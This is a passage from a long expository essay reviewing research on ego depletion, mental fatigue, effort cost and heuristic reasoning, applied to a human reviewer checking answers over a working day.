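The 2025 result has other possible explanations. Both tasks require people to react quickly to things on a screen and hold back an automatic response. Forty minutes of the first might wear out that particular skill, or make people sick of reacting to a screen, without draining a supply of self-control that they also use to resist cookies. The radish experiment didn't have this problem, because resisting food and tracing figures have so little in common. People may also drop out of a long, unpleasant task, especially online, and if more of them abandon the hard version, the two groups no longer match. The close agreement between samples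 makes dropout less likely to be the whole explanation.

People may also have become less careful. *Strong effort manipulations reduce response caution* (Inzlicht, 2019) reports that people respond less cautiously after demanding work, settling for less evidence before they act. In a Go/No-Go task, someone who responds sooner will more often press the key when they should have held back, even if they are as able to stop themselves as before. Similarly, a less cautious reviewer would need less confidence before marking an answer "sound". The finding doesn't show whether people couldn't be more careful or didn't want to be.

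### Did people run out of glucose?

For some years, psychologists thought self-control might run down because it uses up glucose, the brain's main source of energy. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* describes the hypothesis that some brain regions can use glucose faster than the body replaces it, and that this delay limits what they can do. Early experiments fitted the hypothesis well. *Resource Signaling via Blood Glucose in Embodied Decision Making* describes experiments in which a glucose drink offset the depletion effect, but a drink with a calorie-free sweetener did not.

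Researchers then found that people didn't need to swallow the drink. According to *Cognitive Reserve?*, swishing it around the mouth for a few seconds worked immediately, before any sugar could have reached the brain as fuel.

The early evidence also looked too consistent. All nine studies in the original paper supported the hypothesis. If each study had, for illustration, a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, all nine would succeed about once in 500 attempts. A critic who did this calculation with the studies' actual sample sizes and effects concluded that nine successes out of nine was implausible and suggested selective reporting. A later analysis of 19 tests of the hypothesis found similar signs.

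Some researchers now think the taste of glucose signals that more fuel is coming, so the brain can use what it has. This explains the mouth-rinsing results, but a rinse can only reverse depletion if depletion occurs, and the large replications found almost no depletion after short tasks. A reviewer therefore has little reason to expect a sweet drink to restore their judgement. Baumeister and Vohs don't think the brain literally runs out of glucose either, though they still see glucose as the most likely physical basis for depletion.

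### Baumeister and Inzlicht

Baumeister's theory now holds that people conserve their self-control rather than exhaust it. In his account, depleted people could still perform well when offered a good incentive, but were more depleted afterwards, so they must have had some self-control in reserve. Baumeister and Vohs suggest that the brain monitors its use of energy and cuts back when the current rate is unsustainable, well before the energy is gone. In terms of the four-step claim, this moves the theory from "scarcer" towards "costlier". *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review by Baumeister and colleagues, describes the replicability of the effect as "now well established" and recommends longer, stronger first tasks.

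Baumeister goes further in the essay on the effect's triumph, asking readers to name any finding in social psychology with a better replication record. He cites hundreds of significant published results with almost none in the opposite direction, some preregistered successes, and evidence from workplaces. He also cites four multi-laboratory projects, counting two as complete successes and two as partial ones.

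That scoring is generous, because one of the complete successes appears to be an earlier multi-laboratory study led by Dang, in which Vohs and colleagues report an effect of only 0.10. Baumeister also says that a journal editor made the 36-laboratory team bury its positive result in an online supplement, but the paper's abstract mentions it. He argues that the supporting findings can't be due to luck, because luck would have produced just as many opposite results, and those are missing. That argument works only if researchers published both kinds. Someone who believed in depletion and found that people did better after a hard task might well have assumed that the experiment had gone wrong and left it unpublished.

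Baumeister's best argument is that many replications never depleted their participants. This is convincing only if researchers can tell whether participants are depleted before seeing the results of the second task. Otherwise, any null result could be explained as a failure to deplete anyone.

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who once helped to refine the theory of willpower, now thinks the resource model has failed. In *The collapse of ego depletion*, Inzlicht recalls accepting one of the field's highest honours for that work. The 2025 result did not change Inzlicht's mind. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht discloses having worked with Dang and accepts the result as "about as convincing as results get in psychology", but sees it as evidence for ordinary mental fatigue. The theory's originators had insisted that depletion was something different, a drain on a special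 resource that could follow from a few minutes of restraint. Researchers had already studied fatigue for a century and found that it usually takes hours of effort to show. The leading theories held that fatigue makes people less willing to try rather than less able.

On this view, the 2025 result does not make the thousand or so older studies, most of which Inzlicht calls "still dead", any more credible. Testing whether depletion makes people more prejudiced or more likely to buy on impulse would require new studies with a longer first task and about 320 participants.

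Baumeister and Inzlicht now both accept the 2025 result and think the first task has to be long, and Baumeister too calls ego depletion "a kind of fatigue". They disagree about whether this vindicates the theory. Inzlicht has the stronger argument, because the theory grew out of work with radishes and cookies that took only a few minutes, and it gave no reason to expect that people would need half an hour of hard work first. The conservation theory may still be right. It is hard to distinguish from the view that tired people are merely unwilling, since both imply that a good enough reward should restore performance. But the conservation theory also predicts that people who perform better for the reward will do worse later.

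These findings make the phone much less of a worry for the reviewer. Briefly resisting it probably has little or no effect on later self-control, but forty unbroken minutes of demanding work may have a larger one.

### From holding back to judging well

Even if the 2025 effect is what it seems, it concerns a different ability from the one a reviewer most needs. Most depletion experiments measure impulse control, such as resisting temptation or overriding a habit. By Carter and McCullough's count, 104 of the 198 tests in the 2010 meta-analysis ended with a task of this kind, and only eight ended with one about making choices. Many others measured persistence, which is a poor guide to judgement when the task is an impossible puzzle, because giving up early is arguably the better decision.

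The Go/No-Go task resembles one part of reviewing. When nearly all the answers are sound, pressing "sound" becomes a habit, and reviewers have to stop themselves from pressing it when something looks wrong. But in a Go/No-Go task it is usually obvious when to hold back. A reviewer first has to notice that a total is too large or that a step in a proof doesn't follow, and someone with perfect control over their responses could still miss the error. So an effect of 0.31 to 0.35 on holding back can't be converted into a number of missed errors.

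The little evidence on more thoughtful tasks is mixed. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a second meta-analysis by Carter's group, from 2015, which included unpublished studies. The only outcome with a reliable depletion effect was performance on standardised tests, which are closer to a reviewer's work than most laboratory tasks. However, the 36-laboratory study found an effect of just 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, on the watermelon question and others like it, which also require people to reason their way to a plausible answer. But participants in that study had written for only five minutes beforehand. Dang and colleagues' participants had worked for long enough to tire, but their next task only required them to decide whether to press a key.

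## Can tired people not think hard, or do they choose not to?

When a tired reviewer approves a flawed answer, they may have become less capable of deliberate thinking, or only less willing to make the effort. A bonus for every error found should help someone who has stopped trying, but someone who has lost the ability needs a rest. Many psychologists who gave up on the idea of a limited supply of self-control have moved towards the explanation that tired people are less willing to make the effort.

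Effort cost is a person's aversion to mental effort, measured by the reward they give up to avoid it. Researchers often measure it with the N-back task, in which people watch a stream of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In the 3-back version, they keep three letters in mind, in order, and update them each time a new one appears. According to *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, a 2026 review by Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, people rate the harder versions as more effortful and usually pick an easier one if they can. They will give up money, and even accept physical pain, to avoid the hardest.

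### Reasons to ease off

Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed in 2012 that people control themselves less after hard work because their motivation has shifted. Brewer, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Examining Depletion Theories Under Conditions of Within-Task Transfer*, describe this as a shift between "have-to" and "want-to" goals. Students who have worked hard for an experimenter, and get nothing extra for working harder, may feel they have done their part. Their attention also drifts towards whatever they would enjoy more. A reviewer in this state could still redo the arithmetic but would rather look at their phone.

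When tired people don't think hard, it is not entirely by choice. Brewer and colleagues cite an experiment by Inzlicht and Gutsell in which people who had exerted self-control showed a weaker electrical brain response to their own mistakes. If reviewers no longer notice their mistakes, those mistakes can't prompt them to decide whether to try harder.

Robert Kurzban and colleagues start from the fact that people can do only one or two demanding things at a time. Checking an answer therefore has an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same mental capacity, such as planning a holiday or daydreaming. On their account, people experience this as effort, so an unread message makes the next answer harder to concentrate on even if the reviewer never opens it. As the hours pass, the reviewer shifts some attention from the answers to other thoughts, but has as much attention to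 give as before.

Otto and colleagues point out that the opportunity-cost account has trouble explaining why the 3-back task feels more effortful than the 2-back, since daydreaming is presumably worth the same during both. A defender can reply that the 3-back leaves less room for daydreaming. That works, but Otto and colleagues worry that opportunity cost then becomes so flexible that it can explain almost anything. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control*, object instead that people with burnout or depression are often too fatigued to enjoy the alternatives, which is odd if fatigue exists to steer them towards something better.

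A broader theory, the expected value of control, can accommodate both ideas. In this theory, people choose how hard to think by multiplying the payoff by the chance of success and subtracting the effort required. As an invented example, suppose finding an error is worth 10 points to a reviewer. A careful check finds nine errors in ten and takes 2 points of effort, while skimming finds six in ten and takes half a point.

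| Reviewer's state | Value of a careful check | Value of skimming |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 |
| Checking has become costlier | 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 | 5.5 |
| Checking has become less effective | 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 | 5.5 |

The reviewer checks carefully when fresh but skims by the afternoon, whether checking now takes more effort or has become less effective. If the employer then raises the reward to 12 points, the reviewer behaves differently in the two cases. If checking only takes more effort, the reviewer goes back to it, because it is worth 6.8 points and skimming 6.7, and again finds nine errors in ten. If the reviewer has become worse at checking, skimming is still preferable, by 6.7 points to 6.4. A large enough reward would change that too, but the reviewer would still find only seven errors in ten. Because raising the reward can distinguish the two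 cases, many experiments on fatigue offer people money.

### The price of departing from a default

Economists have a more exact way to describe someone who could look harder but doesn't. In the theory of rational inattention, information has a price, and people buy only as much as it is worth to them. They start from a default and depart from it when they have learned enough to justify doing so. The rule is

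P(a|s) = P0(a) exp(u(a,s)/λ) / Σb P0(b) exp(u(b,s)/λ)

Here *a* is an action, such as approving an answer, and *s* is the answer's true state, sound or flawed. P(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action *a* when the answer is in state *s*. P0(a) is the default probability of that action, before the person looks at the answer. u(a,s) is the payoff from action *a* in state *s*, and λ (lambda) is the cost of information, in the same units as the payoff. The function exp raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The sum on the bottom runs over every available action *b*, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

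Suppose a reviewer's default is to approve an answer with probability 0.9 and flag it with probability 0.1. A correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. When the answer is flawed and λ is 0.2, flagging has a weight of 0.1 × exp(5), or 14.8, and approving has a weight of 0.9 × exp(0), or 0.9. The reviewer therefore approves the flawed answer with probability 0.9/15.7, or about 6%. If λ rises to 0.3, the weight of flagging falls to 0.1 × exp(3.33), or 2.8, and the reviewer approves about 24% of flawed answers.

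A modest rise in the effort of checking has quadrupled the number of flawed answers the reviewer misses. It hardly affects judgements of sound answers, because the reviewer already leans towards accepting them and wrongly flags fewer than one in 200 at either level of effort. If nine in ten answers are sound, overall accuracy falls only from about 99% to 97%.

The example holds the default fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. In the full theory the default adjusts until it matches how often the person takes each action overall. With nine in ten answers sound, a reviewer facing the higher cost would come to approve more readily, and would let through about 32% of flawed answers instead of 24%. (A study of nurses' decisions, which comes up in the section on professionals, uses the same theory.)

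Only the ratio of the payoff to λ, the effort of getting information, matters in this rule. Raising the payoff from 1 to 1.5 exactly cancels the rise in λ and brings the misses back to 6%. Likewise, a reviewer who now cares only two-thirds as much about a correct verdict will make the same mistakes as one for whom looking takes more effort. Lost ability can be the reason it takes more effort, as when someone has to read a proof three times to follow it instead of once. The rule describes how a tired reviewer might err, but we can't tell from a log of verdicts that fits it whether the reviewer was unable or unwilling to think hard.

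### Does a break bring the cost down?

Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, tracked how people's willingness to exert effort changed from one decision to the next. They gave 36 people 216 choices between resting for five seconds, for 1 credit, and squeezing a handle for five seconds at 30%, 39% or 48% of their maximum strength, for 6 to 10 credits. In an earlier test, people had to carry out only one choice in ten, so they stayed fresh, and they accepted each of these offers at least 95% of the time. When they had to carry out every choice, they increasingly turned down work as the session went on, especially the hard squeezes. Yet when they accepted, they managed the squeeze at least about 97% of the time, so they were mostly refusing work they could have done.

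Müller and colleagues explained these choices with two kinds of fatigue. Recoverable fatigue rises after each effort, more so after harder ones, and falls during rest. Unrecoverable fatigue also rises with each effort, but short rests don't reduce it. The higher the total of the two, the more a given effort counts against the reward on offer. People differ in how fast each kind builds up and how quickly they recover. This model predicted people's choices better than models with only one kind of fatigue or none.

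Suppose that each hour of checking gives a reviewer 4 units of recoverable fatigue and 1 unit of unrecoverable fatigue, and that a fifteen-minute break removes 4 units of the recoverable kind. A reviewer who takes a break every hour starts the seventh hour with no recoverable fatigue but 6 units of unrecoverable fatigue, so checking still takes more effort than it did in the first hour. "Unrecoverable" only means that a few seconds' rest within the session didn't help. We can't tell from the experiment whether lunch or a night's sleep would.

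Squeezing a handle is different from checking a proof, so Matthews, Pisauro and colleagues (2023), in *Computational mechanisms underlying the dynamics of physical and cognitive fatigue*, ran one study with the handle and another with mental arithmetic. In the arithmetic study, people added or subtracted six numbers shown in quick succession, then had a second and a half to pick the total from three options. They rated their fatigue after every trial. In both studies, fatigue rose and fell with the effort people had just made, and it predicted whether they would take on more. In the arithmetic study, making a mistake also raised fatigue, even though people gave their ratings before they learned whether they had been right. If reviewing works the same way, an hour spent on answers the reviewer can't settle would be more tiring than an hour spent on equally laborious answers that they can.

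### Prizes and harder goals

Both of those experiments measured what people chose to do. Brewer and colleagues instead tested whether a prize could undo the effect of tiredness on performance. They used a task so simple that practice hardly helps. A row of zeros on a screen starts counting up at unpredictable moments, and the person presses the space bar to stop it. In each pair of participants, one did the task for 30 minutes while the other watched, and then both did it for 30 minutes. In the first quarter of the second half-hour, those who had already been working took an average of 439 milliseconds to respond, compared with 394 for those who had been watching. The gap then closed as the fresh partners slowed down too.

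In a later experiment, the researchers told half of the pairs that whoever did better in the second half-hour would win a $10 gift card, and put the card on the desk between them. Without the prize, the tired partners again started more slowly than the fresh ones, at 398 milliseconds against 368. With the prize, the tired partners averaged 353 milliseconds, close to their fresh partners' 351 and faster than the fresh people who had no prize. The tired partners won in 15 of the 30 pairs.

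Brewer and colleagues also examined the spread of response times. Lapses of attention should produce a few very slow responses, whereas low motivation should make every response slightly slow. The tired partners were slightly slow throughout and had no more very slow responses than the fresh ones, which the researchers took as a sign of lower motivation. They acknowledge that the distinction isn't clear-cut, because the tired partners' very slow responses also increased from the first half-hour to the second, and the prize prevented that too. The evidence that the prize helped tired people more than fresh ones is also weak. The difference fell just short of statistical significance for average response times, though it was significant for the measure of general slowness.

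The most careful test of the idea that tired people are merely unwilling to think hard gave it less support. If a prize restores a tired person's performance, the person may have been holding back, or may have lost some capacity and be working harder to compensate. *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion* (Mlynski, Roth and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study of 172 people, tried to separate these explanations by measuring effort directly. It used systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure after each heartbeat, which rises with mental effort. If tired people are merely holding back, their blood pressure should rise less than fresh people's when no money is at stake, and just as much when it is. If they are compensating for lost capacity, it should rise more than fresh people's when money is at stake.

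Half of the participants spent 21 minutes on three demanding tasks that became harder whenever they did well. The others watched nature films and did easy sums. Everyone then named the ink colour of colour words, with an extra rule for the word "yellow", either for no extra pay or for 2 cents per correct answer. Extra pay made people try harder, as measured by blood pressure, which rose by 4 to 4.6 units in the groups that received it and by about 1.5 in the others. People who had done the demanding tasks said they felt considerably more tired, but they tried no less hard than the others, with or without extra pay. All four groups performed about equally well.

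Neither explanation predicted this result. But tired people had done no worse, so there was no lost performance for the money to restore. The demanding tasks were also shorter than the 30 to 40 minutes that Dang and colleagues found effective, and the study could easily have missed an effect as small as theirs. The study does show that people can feel tired without trying less, and that trying harder doesn't always improve their performance. A bonus may therefore make reviewers put in more effort without finding more errors.

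Goals can have a similar effect to money. In the three experiments in *Effects of goal-setting on sustained attention and attention lapses* (Strayer, Robison and Unsworth, 2023), students pressed one of four keys to show where an X had appeared. In the first, telling people to respond within 400 milliseconds made their slowest responses quicker than those of people told simply to be fast and accurate. In the second, the target fell from 450 milliseconds to 400 and then to 350 over about 25 minutes. People given these targets kept up their speed over that time, while people with a vague goal slowed down. The third experiment, done in person with slightly harder targets that also tightened over time, had the same result.

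Harder goals helped people stay quick, which should not have happened if they had run out of whatever they needed to do so. Matthew Robison, one of the researchers, concludes in Discover's *Mental Fatigue Has Psychological Triggers* that mental fatigue is largely psychological, but he goes too far in writing that people with harder goals showed "no signs of mental fatigue". When the experimenters interrupted people to ask what they were thinking about, both groups reported more stray thoughts as the task went on, and the goals made no detectable difference.

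Strayer and Unsworth (2025), in *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting*, repeated the experiment with 80 students and measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. The group with harder goals showed larger pupil responses and reported less mind-wandering than the other group. This time it also got faster, from 429 milliseconds in the first third to 402 in the last, but it made about twice as many errors as the other group (4.1% against 2.0%). The researchers had asked both groups to stay above 95% accuracy, and they note that the faster group did so. Their main results also held up when they adjusted for accuracy. Still, if a company set its reviewers harder and harder speed targets, they might well work faster but miss more errors.

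Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, had 595 students watch for a zero among Ds and backward Ds that flashed about once a second. Everyone got a ten-second pause after each of the five blocks, and half of them also saw their score. Students who didn't see their score got steadily worse at telling zeros from Ds, while those who did barely declined and missed fewer zeros without raising more false alarms. Robison and colleagues argue that a depleted resource can explain why feedback improves performance in general, since people may put more of what they have into the task, but can't easily explain why performance holds steady when the feedback group got no more rest than the other.

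Rewards don't always have this effect. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) recall an earlier study in which they rewarded and punished people throughout a long attention task. Performance was better overall but declined just the same, as it should if a resource was running out. They thought it was also possible that people had less reason to try towards the end of a task because there was less left to win. As their title indicates, anticipating a reward could reduce the decline.

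A limited resource could still explain all of these results. If people conserve their self-control, as Baumeister now holds, a prize or a goal may lead them to use more of it. Brewer and colleagues and Strayer and colleagues ended their sessions when the prize or the last target did, so they couldn't see whether people did worse afterwards because of the extra effort. Their tasks also called for speed and alertness more than thought, and the longest lasted an hour, a sixth of a reviewer's day.

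### Six hours of hard tasks

Wiehler and colleagues, at the Paris Brain Institute, ran sessions much closer in length to a working day. They trained 40 people the day before, then had them work for six and a quarter hours at tasks in which a new letter appeared every 1.6 seconds. In one task, the letter's colour told people whether to judge if it was a vowel or if it was a capital. The other was the N-back. Twenty-four people did hard versions, with 12 rule changes in every 24 letters and a 3-back memory task. Sixteen did easy versions, with one rule change and a 1-back. Because both groups worked for the same length of time at similar tasks, any difference between them should reflect how hard they had to think, not just boredom or the time of day.

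After every 24 letters, participants made four choices about money. Each choice was between €50 with a drawback and a smaller reward with little or none of it. The drawback could be a wait before the money arrived, half an hour of the rule-switching task after the experiment, half an hour on an exercise bike, or the risk of winning nothing in a lottery. The researchers had adjusted the smaller rewards for each person beforehand, so that everyone began the day choosing the smaller reward about half the time.

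Two of the usual signs of fatigue were similar in both groups. Accuracy stayed above 80% and fell slightly over the day, but no more in the group doing the hard versions. Both groups also reported feeling more tired, at about the same rate. But people in the hard group increasingly took the smaller reward to avoid waiting, thinking or cycling, while those in the easy group hardly changed their choices. Neither group became more cautious about the lottery. Wiehler and colleagues argue that waiting and exertion both take self-control and accepting a risk doesn't, so exerting self-control must have become more taxing.

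Being sick of switching rules would explain why people in the hard group avoided another half-hour of it, but not why they became less willing to wait for a bank transfer. Wiehler and colleagues also found no sign that tired people had switched to time-saving shortcuts, such as taking the simplest option without weighing up the alternatives. If they had, they should have chosen faster as the day went on, and they didn't. They also should have favoured the less demanding option most when it involved no effort or delay, which makes it easiest to evaluate, but the shift towards it was just as large when it involved a little. Tired people's pupils did widen less while they were choosing, which suggests that they put less effort into the decision even though they took as long over it.

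The researchers attribute the steady accuracy to the money people earned for correct answers on the letter tasks. People could see what they would gain by continuing to concentrate, and it was worth the extra effort. The benefit of thinking carefully about a choice between two rewards was harder to see. Reviewing could resemble either task. Reviewers who get prompt feedback and are paid for accuracy have a clear reason to keep concentrating, as in the letter tasks, while those who never hear whether their verdicts were right have much less reason to make the effort.

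This is good evidence that people can still do the same work after six hours of hard mental effort, but limited evidence about reviewing, because the participants were applying a few rules they had practised to better than 90% accuracy. Wiehler and colleagues begin with the example of professional chess players, who typically start making mistakes after four or five hours that they wouldn't make when rested. Those players presumably want to win, so either thinking hard now takes more effort than even a professional is willing to make, or their ability to plan moves, which nobody can reduce to a practised rule, has declined in a way that the letter tasks would not reveal.

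### A chemical cost?

Wiehler and colleagues scanned people's brains in the first, third and fifth of the day's five sessions to find out why control might start to take more effort. They were looking for a substance that hard thinking uses up or leaves behind. Their main candidate was glutamate, the chemical that most brain cells use to excite one another. Cells need it, but too much in the spaces between them disrupts signalling and can damage them. The scans measured glutamate in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that people use to override routine responses, and in the visual cortex for comparison.

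By the end of the day, people in the hard group had more glutamate in the prefrontal region than people in the easy group, and there was no such difference in the visual cortex. The gap opened because the level fell in the easy group, which the researchers hadn't expected. It hadn't clearly risen in the hard group, so the result doesn't directly show that hard thinking makes glutamate build up. The researchers suggest that everyone arrived with a high level, perhaps because lying in a scanner and following new instructions is demanding. On this account, the easy group cleared the excess during the day, while in the hard group new glutamate replaced what the brain cleared. This may be right, but the researchers came up with the explanation after seeing the results.

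A second measurement, how freely glutamate and its close relative glutamine diffused in the prefrontal region, did rise in the hard group as the day went on. This could mean that more of them were outside the cells, where molecules have more room to move. People whose diffusion rose more also shifted further towards options that needed less effort or a shorter wait (r = 0.43). The correlation between this shift and the amount of glutamate was weaker and could easily be chance. Wiehler and colleagues list other possible reasons for the faster diffusion, such as a change in the balance between glutamate and glutamine, which the scan couldn't tell apart.

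The researchers acknowledge that their results are correlational. Showing that glutamate makes thinking more effortful would require changing its level and testing whether people's choices change too. The researchers also can't yet explain why glutamate builds up in the prefrontal cortex but not in the visual cortex, which also works all day. Only glutamate, out of several chemicals measured in a sample of 40, showed the predicted pattern, so a larger replication would be more useful than further theorising.

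The choice between "can't" and "won't" may be too simple. If glutamate or something like it does build up during hard thinking, people would ease off to keep it within safe limits. They would look unwilling, because they could still think hard for a good enough reward. But their unwillingness would have a physical cause, and rest or sleep would relieve it more reliably than encouragement.

### Does thinking use much energy?

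Hard thinking burns fuel, as a popular version of the biological account says, but only in small amounts. Otto and colleagues estimate that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Roughly four-fifths of that keeps the brain in its normal working state, and only the remaining fifth varies with what the person is doing. The variable part is therefore about 4% of the body's energy, or some 80 kilocalories a day for someone who uses 2,000. This has to cover all of the day's mental activity, so the extra energy needed to check a difficult answer instead of an easy one must be a small part of it.

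Wiehler and colleagues cite the widely shared view that the brain's total energy consumption is constant, whatever a person is thinking about. They add that a general shortage of fuel ought to affect vision too, yet people don't find seeing exhausting. Otto and colleagues, by contrast, call the part of consumption that varies "non-negligible". The two positions are closer than they seem, because the extra energy use is brief and local, so it can hardly change the total. This counts against the idea that a tired reviewer's brain has run short of energy, but it leaves open whether a particular region has run short of something or accumulated too much of it.

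Brains may also save energy when they have plenty of it. Otto and colleagues describe recent work in which scientists increased the energy supply to memory circuits in flies and mice, and the animals stored long-term memories better. The circuits had evidently been working below capacity. If human thinking is restrained in a similar way, mental effort could feel burdensome because the brain evolved to save energy, even when the reviewer is well fed.

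Otto and colleagues compare three explanations of effort cost. The first is that demanding tasks share the same mental machinery, so people have to shut out everything else to avoid mixing them up. This fits evidence that people dislike switching between tasks and would rather keep updating what is in memory than hold the same thing there for a long time. For a reviewer, keeping one assumption in mind through a long proof might take more effort than looking up a series of facts. The second explanation, which is the idea behind rational inattention, is that effort cost depends on how far people have to move from what they believed or would have done by default. The third is based on the brain's wiring. Some patterns of activity take more energy because they are hard to reach and unstable once reached. The regions best placed to produce and maintain these patterns include those people use for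 deliberate control.

All three explain why a hard task takes more effort than an easy one. They explain less well why the same task should take more effort at three in the afternoon than at nine in the morning, so we still need an account like Kurzban's or Wiehler's.

They also don't easily explain why people sometimes work intensely for hours and hardly feel it. Otto and colleagues suggest that the feeling of effort may depend on how much progress people sense for the energy they put in. A programmer absorbed in a problem at the right level of difficulty uses plenty of energy but can tell they are making progress. Someone reading an argument for the fourth time and still not following it also uses energy, but sees no progress. If that is right, how tired a reviewer feels by three in the afternoon will depend on how many of the day's answers they settled, as well as on how long they have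 been working.

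## Do tired people fall back on heuristics?

Dual-process accounts of fatigue predict that tired reviewers will rely on shortcuts, passing a flawed answer because it is tidy or flagging a sound one because it is messy. *Man my brain tired* (2008), a commentary on early depletion research, argues that a dual-process model of depletion makes clear, testable predictions. To test the prediction about shortcuts, researchers have to look at which mistakes people make, because scores could also fall if reviewers became less willing to think hard and marked answers carelessly or skipped the difficult ones.

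Suppose 100 people answer the bat-and-ball question by choosing from four options: 5 cents (the correct answer), 10 cents and two other wrong answers. The table gives invented results for a fresh group and for three ways tiredness might change those results.

| Group | 5 cents (correct) | 10 cents (tempting) | Other wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Tired, relying more on heuristics | 34 | 56 | 10 | 0 |
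| Tired, answering more randomly | 34 | 40 | 26 | 0 |
| Tired, avoiding effort | 34 | 42 | 9 | 15 |

All three tired groups give 34 right answers, so they can't be distinguished by score. In the group relying more on heuristics, the extra mistakes are all "10 cents". In the random group, 40 people pick an option blindly, which makes "10 cents" less common than it was among fresh people. In the group avoiding effort, 15 people leave the question blank. Using a heuristic also saves effort, but people who want to save effort can skip questions, quit early or choose easier work without favouring any particular wrong answer.

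### How easily do people switch to intuition?

Researchers counted answers in roughly this way in a preregistered online experiment with 3,667 people. Their five-question test had three puzzles like Frederick's, one belief-bias argument and one question about probability. People given no special treatment averaged 2.24 correct answers and 2.53 tempting wrong ones. The researchers also tried 14 common techniques for making people more intuitive or more reflective, each on a separate group.

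Most of the techniques had little effect. A five-second time limit moved people towards intuitive answers by d = 0.35, although only 30% of the answers arrived in time. Remembering a pattern of dots moved them by at most 0.23. Paying for correct answers increased reflection by 0.18, and forcing people to wait 10 or 20 seconds before answering made no detectable difference. The strongest technique, at 0.58, was a training exercise that explained three common biases and had people summarise what they had learned. A shorter version without the explanations or the summary reached 0.31. The time limits also increased wrong answers that weren't the intuitive ones, so they made people's answers more random as well as more intuitive. The memory load increased intuitive answers without detectably increasing other wrong answers.

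These techniques mostly affect people while they are answering. Work done beforehand can only affect their answers if its effect lasts after the work ends, so the effect could easily be smaller, though several hours of work might make up for that. A study needs about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35, and about 300 for an effect of 0.23. Most of the studies that support the heuristic account had 20 or fewer in each group.

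### Logic problems after a silent film

The best-known experiments on depletion and reasoning come from this small-sample period. Schmeichel, Vohs and Baumeister (2003), in *Intellectual Performance and Ego Depletion*, predicted that using self-control would impair reasoning but not simpler mental work. They showed 24 students a silent six-minute film of a woman being interviewed, with unrelated words at the bottom of the screen. They told half the students not to look at the words. All the students then had ten minutes to solve 13 logic problems from the GRE, the American entrance exam for graduate school.

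The students who had ignored the words got an average of 3.5 problems right, compared with 7.2 for the others (d = 1.61). They attempted 5.3 problems, against 8.9, and got 65% of those right, against 81%. Most of the gap came from attempting fewer problems. With the other group's accuracy, they would still have got only about 4.3 right.

The results from Schmeichel and colleagues don't look much like a switch to heuristics. Shortcuts are quick, so people using them should have got through more problems in the ten minutes. Instead, speed and accuracy both fell, which the researchers describe as a fairly global impairment. They scored the answers only as right or wrong, so we can't tell whether the extra mistakes were the tempting ones that heuristics would produce.

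In their second experiment, 37 students watched an upsetting film about pollution, and half of them had to suppress their feelings. Everyone then took a test of vocabulary, general knowledge and arithmetic, followed by 20 estimation questions, such as how long it takes to iron a shirt. The students who had suppressed their feelings averaged 10.2 acceptable estimates, compared with 12.1 for the others (d = 0.69), but did about as well on the first test. The results of a third experiment were similar, with worse reading comprehension but no loss in memorising nonsense syllables.

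The contrast between the two tests matters more to dual-process theory than the drop in estimation does, because it suggests that depletion affects Type 2 thinking in particular. But when Schmeichel and colleagues directly compared the effects on the two tests in the second experiment, the difference was not statistically significant. Only the knowledge test was timed, so the tests also differed in more than the kind of thinking they required.

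The size of the effect on logic problems is another reason for caution. In a study of 24 people, a difference has to reach about d = 0.85 to be statistically significant, so any significant result will look large even if the true effect is small. The 36-laboratory study later found almost no effect on the same kind of estimation question, although it used a different first task.

### Decoys

A better test uses a choice in which a heuristic favours one option. Masicampo and Baumeister (2008), in *Toward a Physiology of Dual-Process Reasoning and Judgment*, asked 121 students to imagine choosing an apartment. One was 450 square feet and 7 miles from campus, and another was 800 square feet and 15 miles away. Each student also saw a decoy that was both smaller and farther from campus than one of these two. For some students the decoy was 350 square feet and 10 miles away, which made it worse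 than the small apartment, and for others it was 700 square feet and 18 miles away, which made it worse than the large one.

Nobody chose a decoy, but people tended to prefer whichever apartment looked good beside it, a bias that psychologists call the attraction effect. This effect makes it easier to distinguish heuristics from random choice. If depleted people rely more on easy comparisons, the decoy should influence them more. If they choose at random, it should influence them less, and a few of them should pick the decoy itself.

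Before choosing, all the students drank lemonade and watched the film with the distracting words, which half of them (the depleted group) had to ignore. Among students who drank sugar-free lemonade, 95% of the depleted group chose the small apartment when the decoy favoured it and 31% when the decoy favoured the large one, a gap of 64 percentage points. In the other group, the figures were 92% and 62%, a gap of 31 points. Among students whose lemonade contained sugar, the gaps were 14 points for the depleted group and 19 for the other group.

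The attraction effect doubled without sugar, as the heuristic account predicts. But nearly all of the difference came from two groups of 13 students who saw the decoy that favoured the large apartment. Four of the 13 depleted students chose the small apartment, compared with eight of the 13 in the other group. If four more depleted students had chosen it, the doubling would have disappeared. Among students who drank sugar-free lemonade, the direct comparison between depleted and non-depleted students was not significant. Masicampo and Baumeister found a significant result only when they added the non-depleted students who had drunk sugar.

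They were following up a finding by Pocheptsova, Amir and colleagues (2009), in *Deciding Without Resources*, then still unpublished. *Influence of divided attention on the attraction effect in multialternative choice*, a later paper on the same bias, says the finding was that the attraction effect increased after people had named the ink colours of colour words or done another task requiring self-control. The result has therefore been found more than once, but Baumeister was an author of both the original paper and the follow-up. Banker and colleagues (2017), in *Sticky anchor hypothesis*, claim more broadly that depletion leaves people more susceptible to situational cues.

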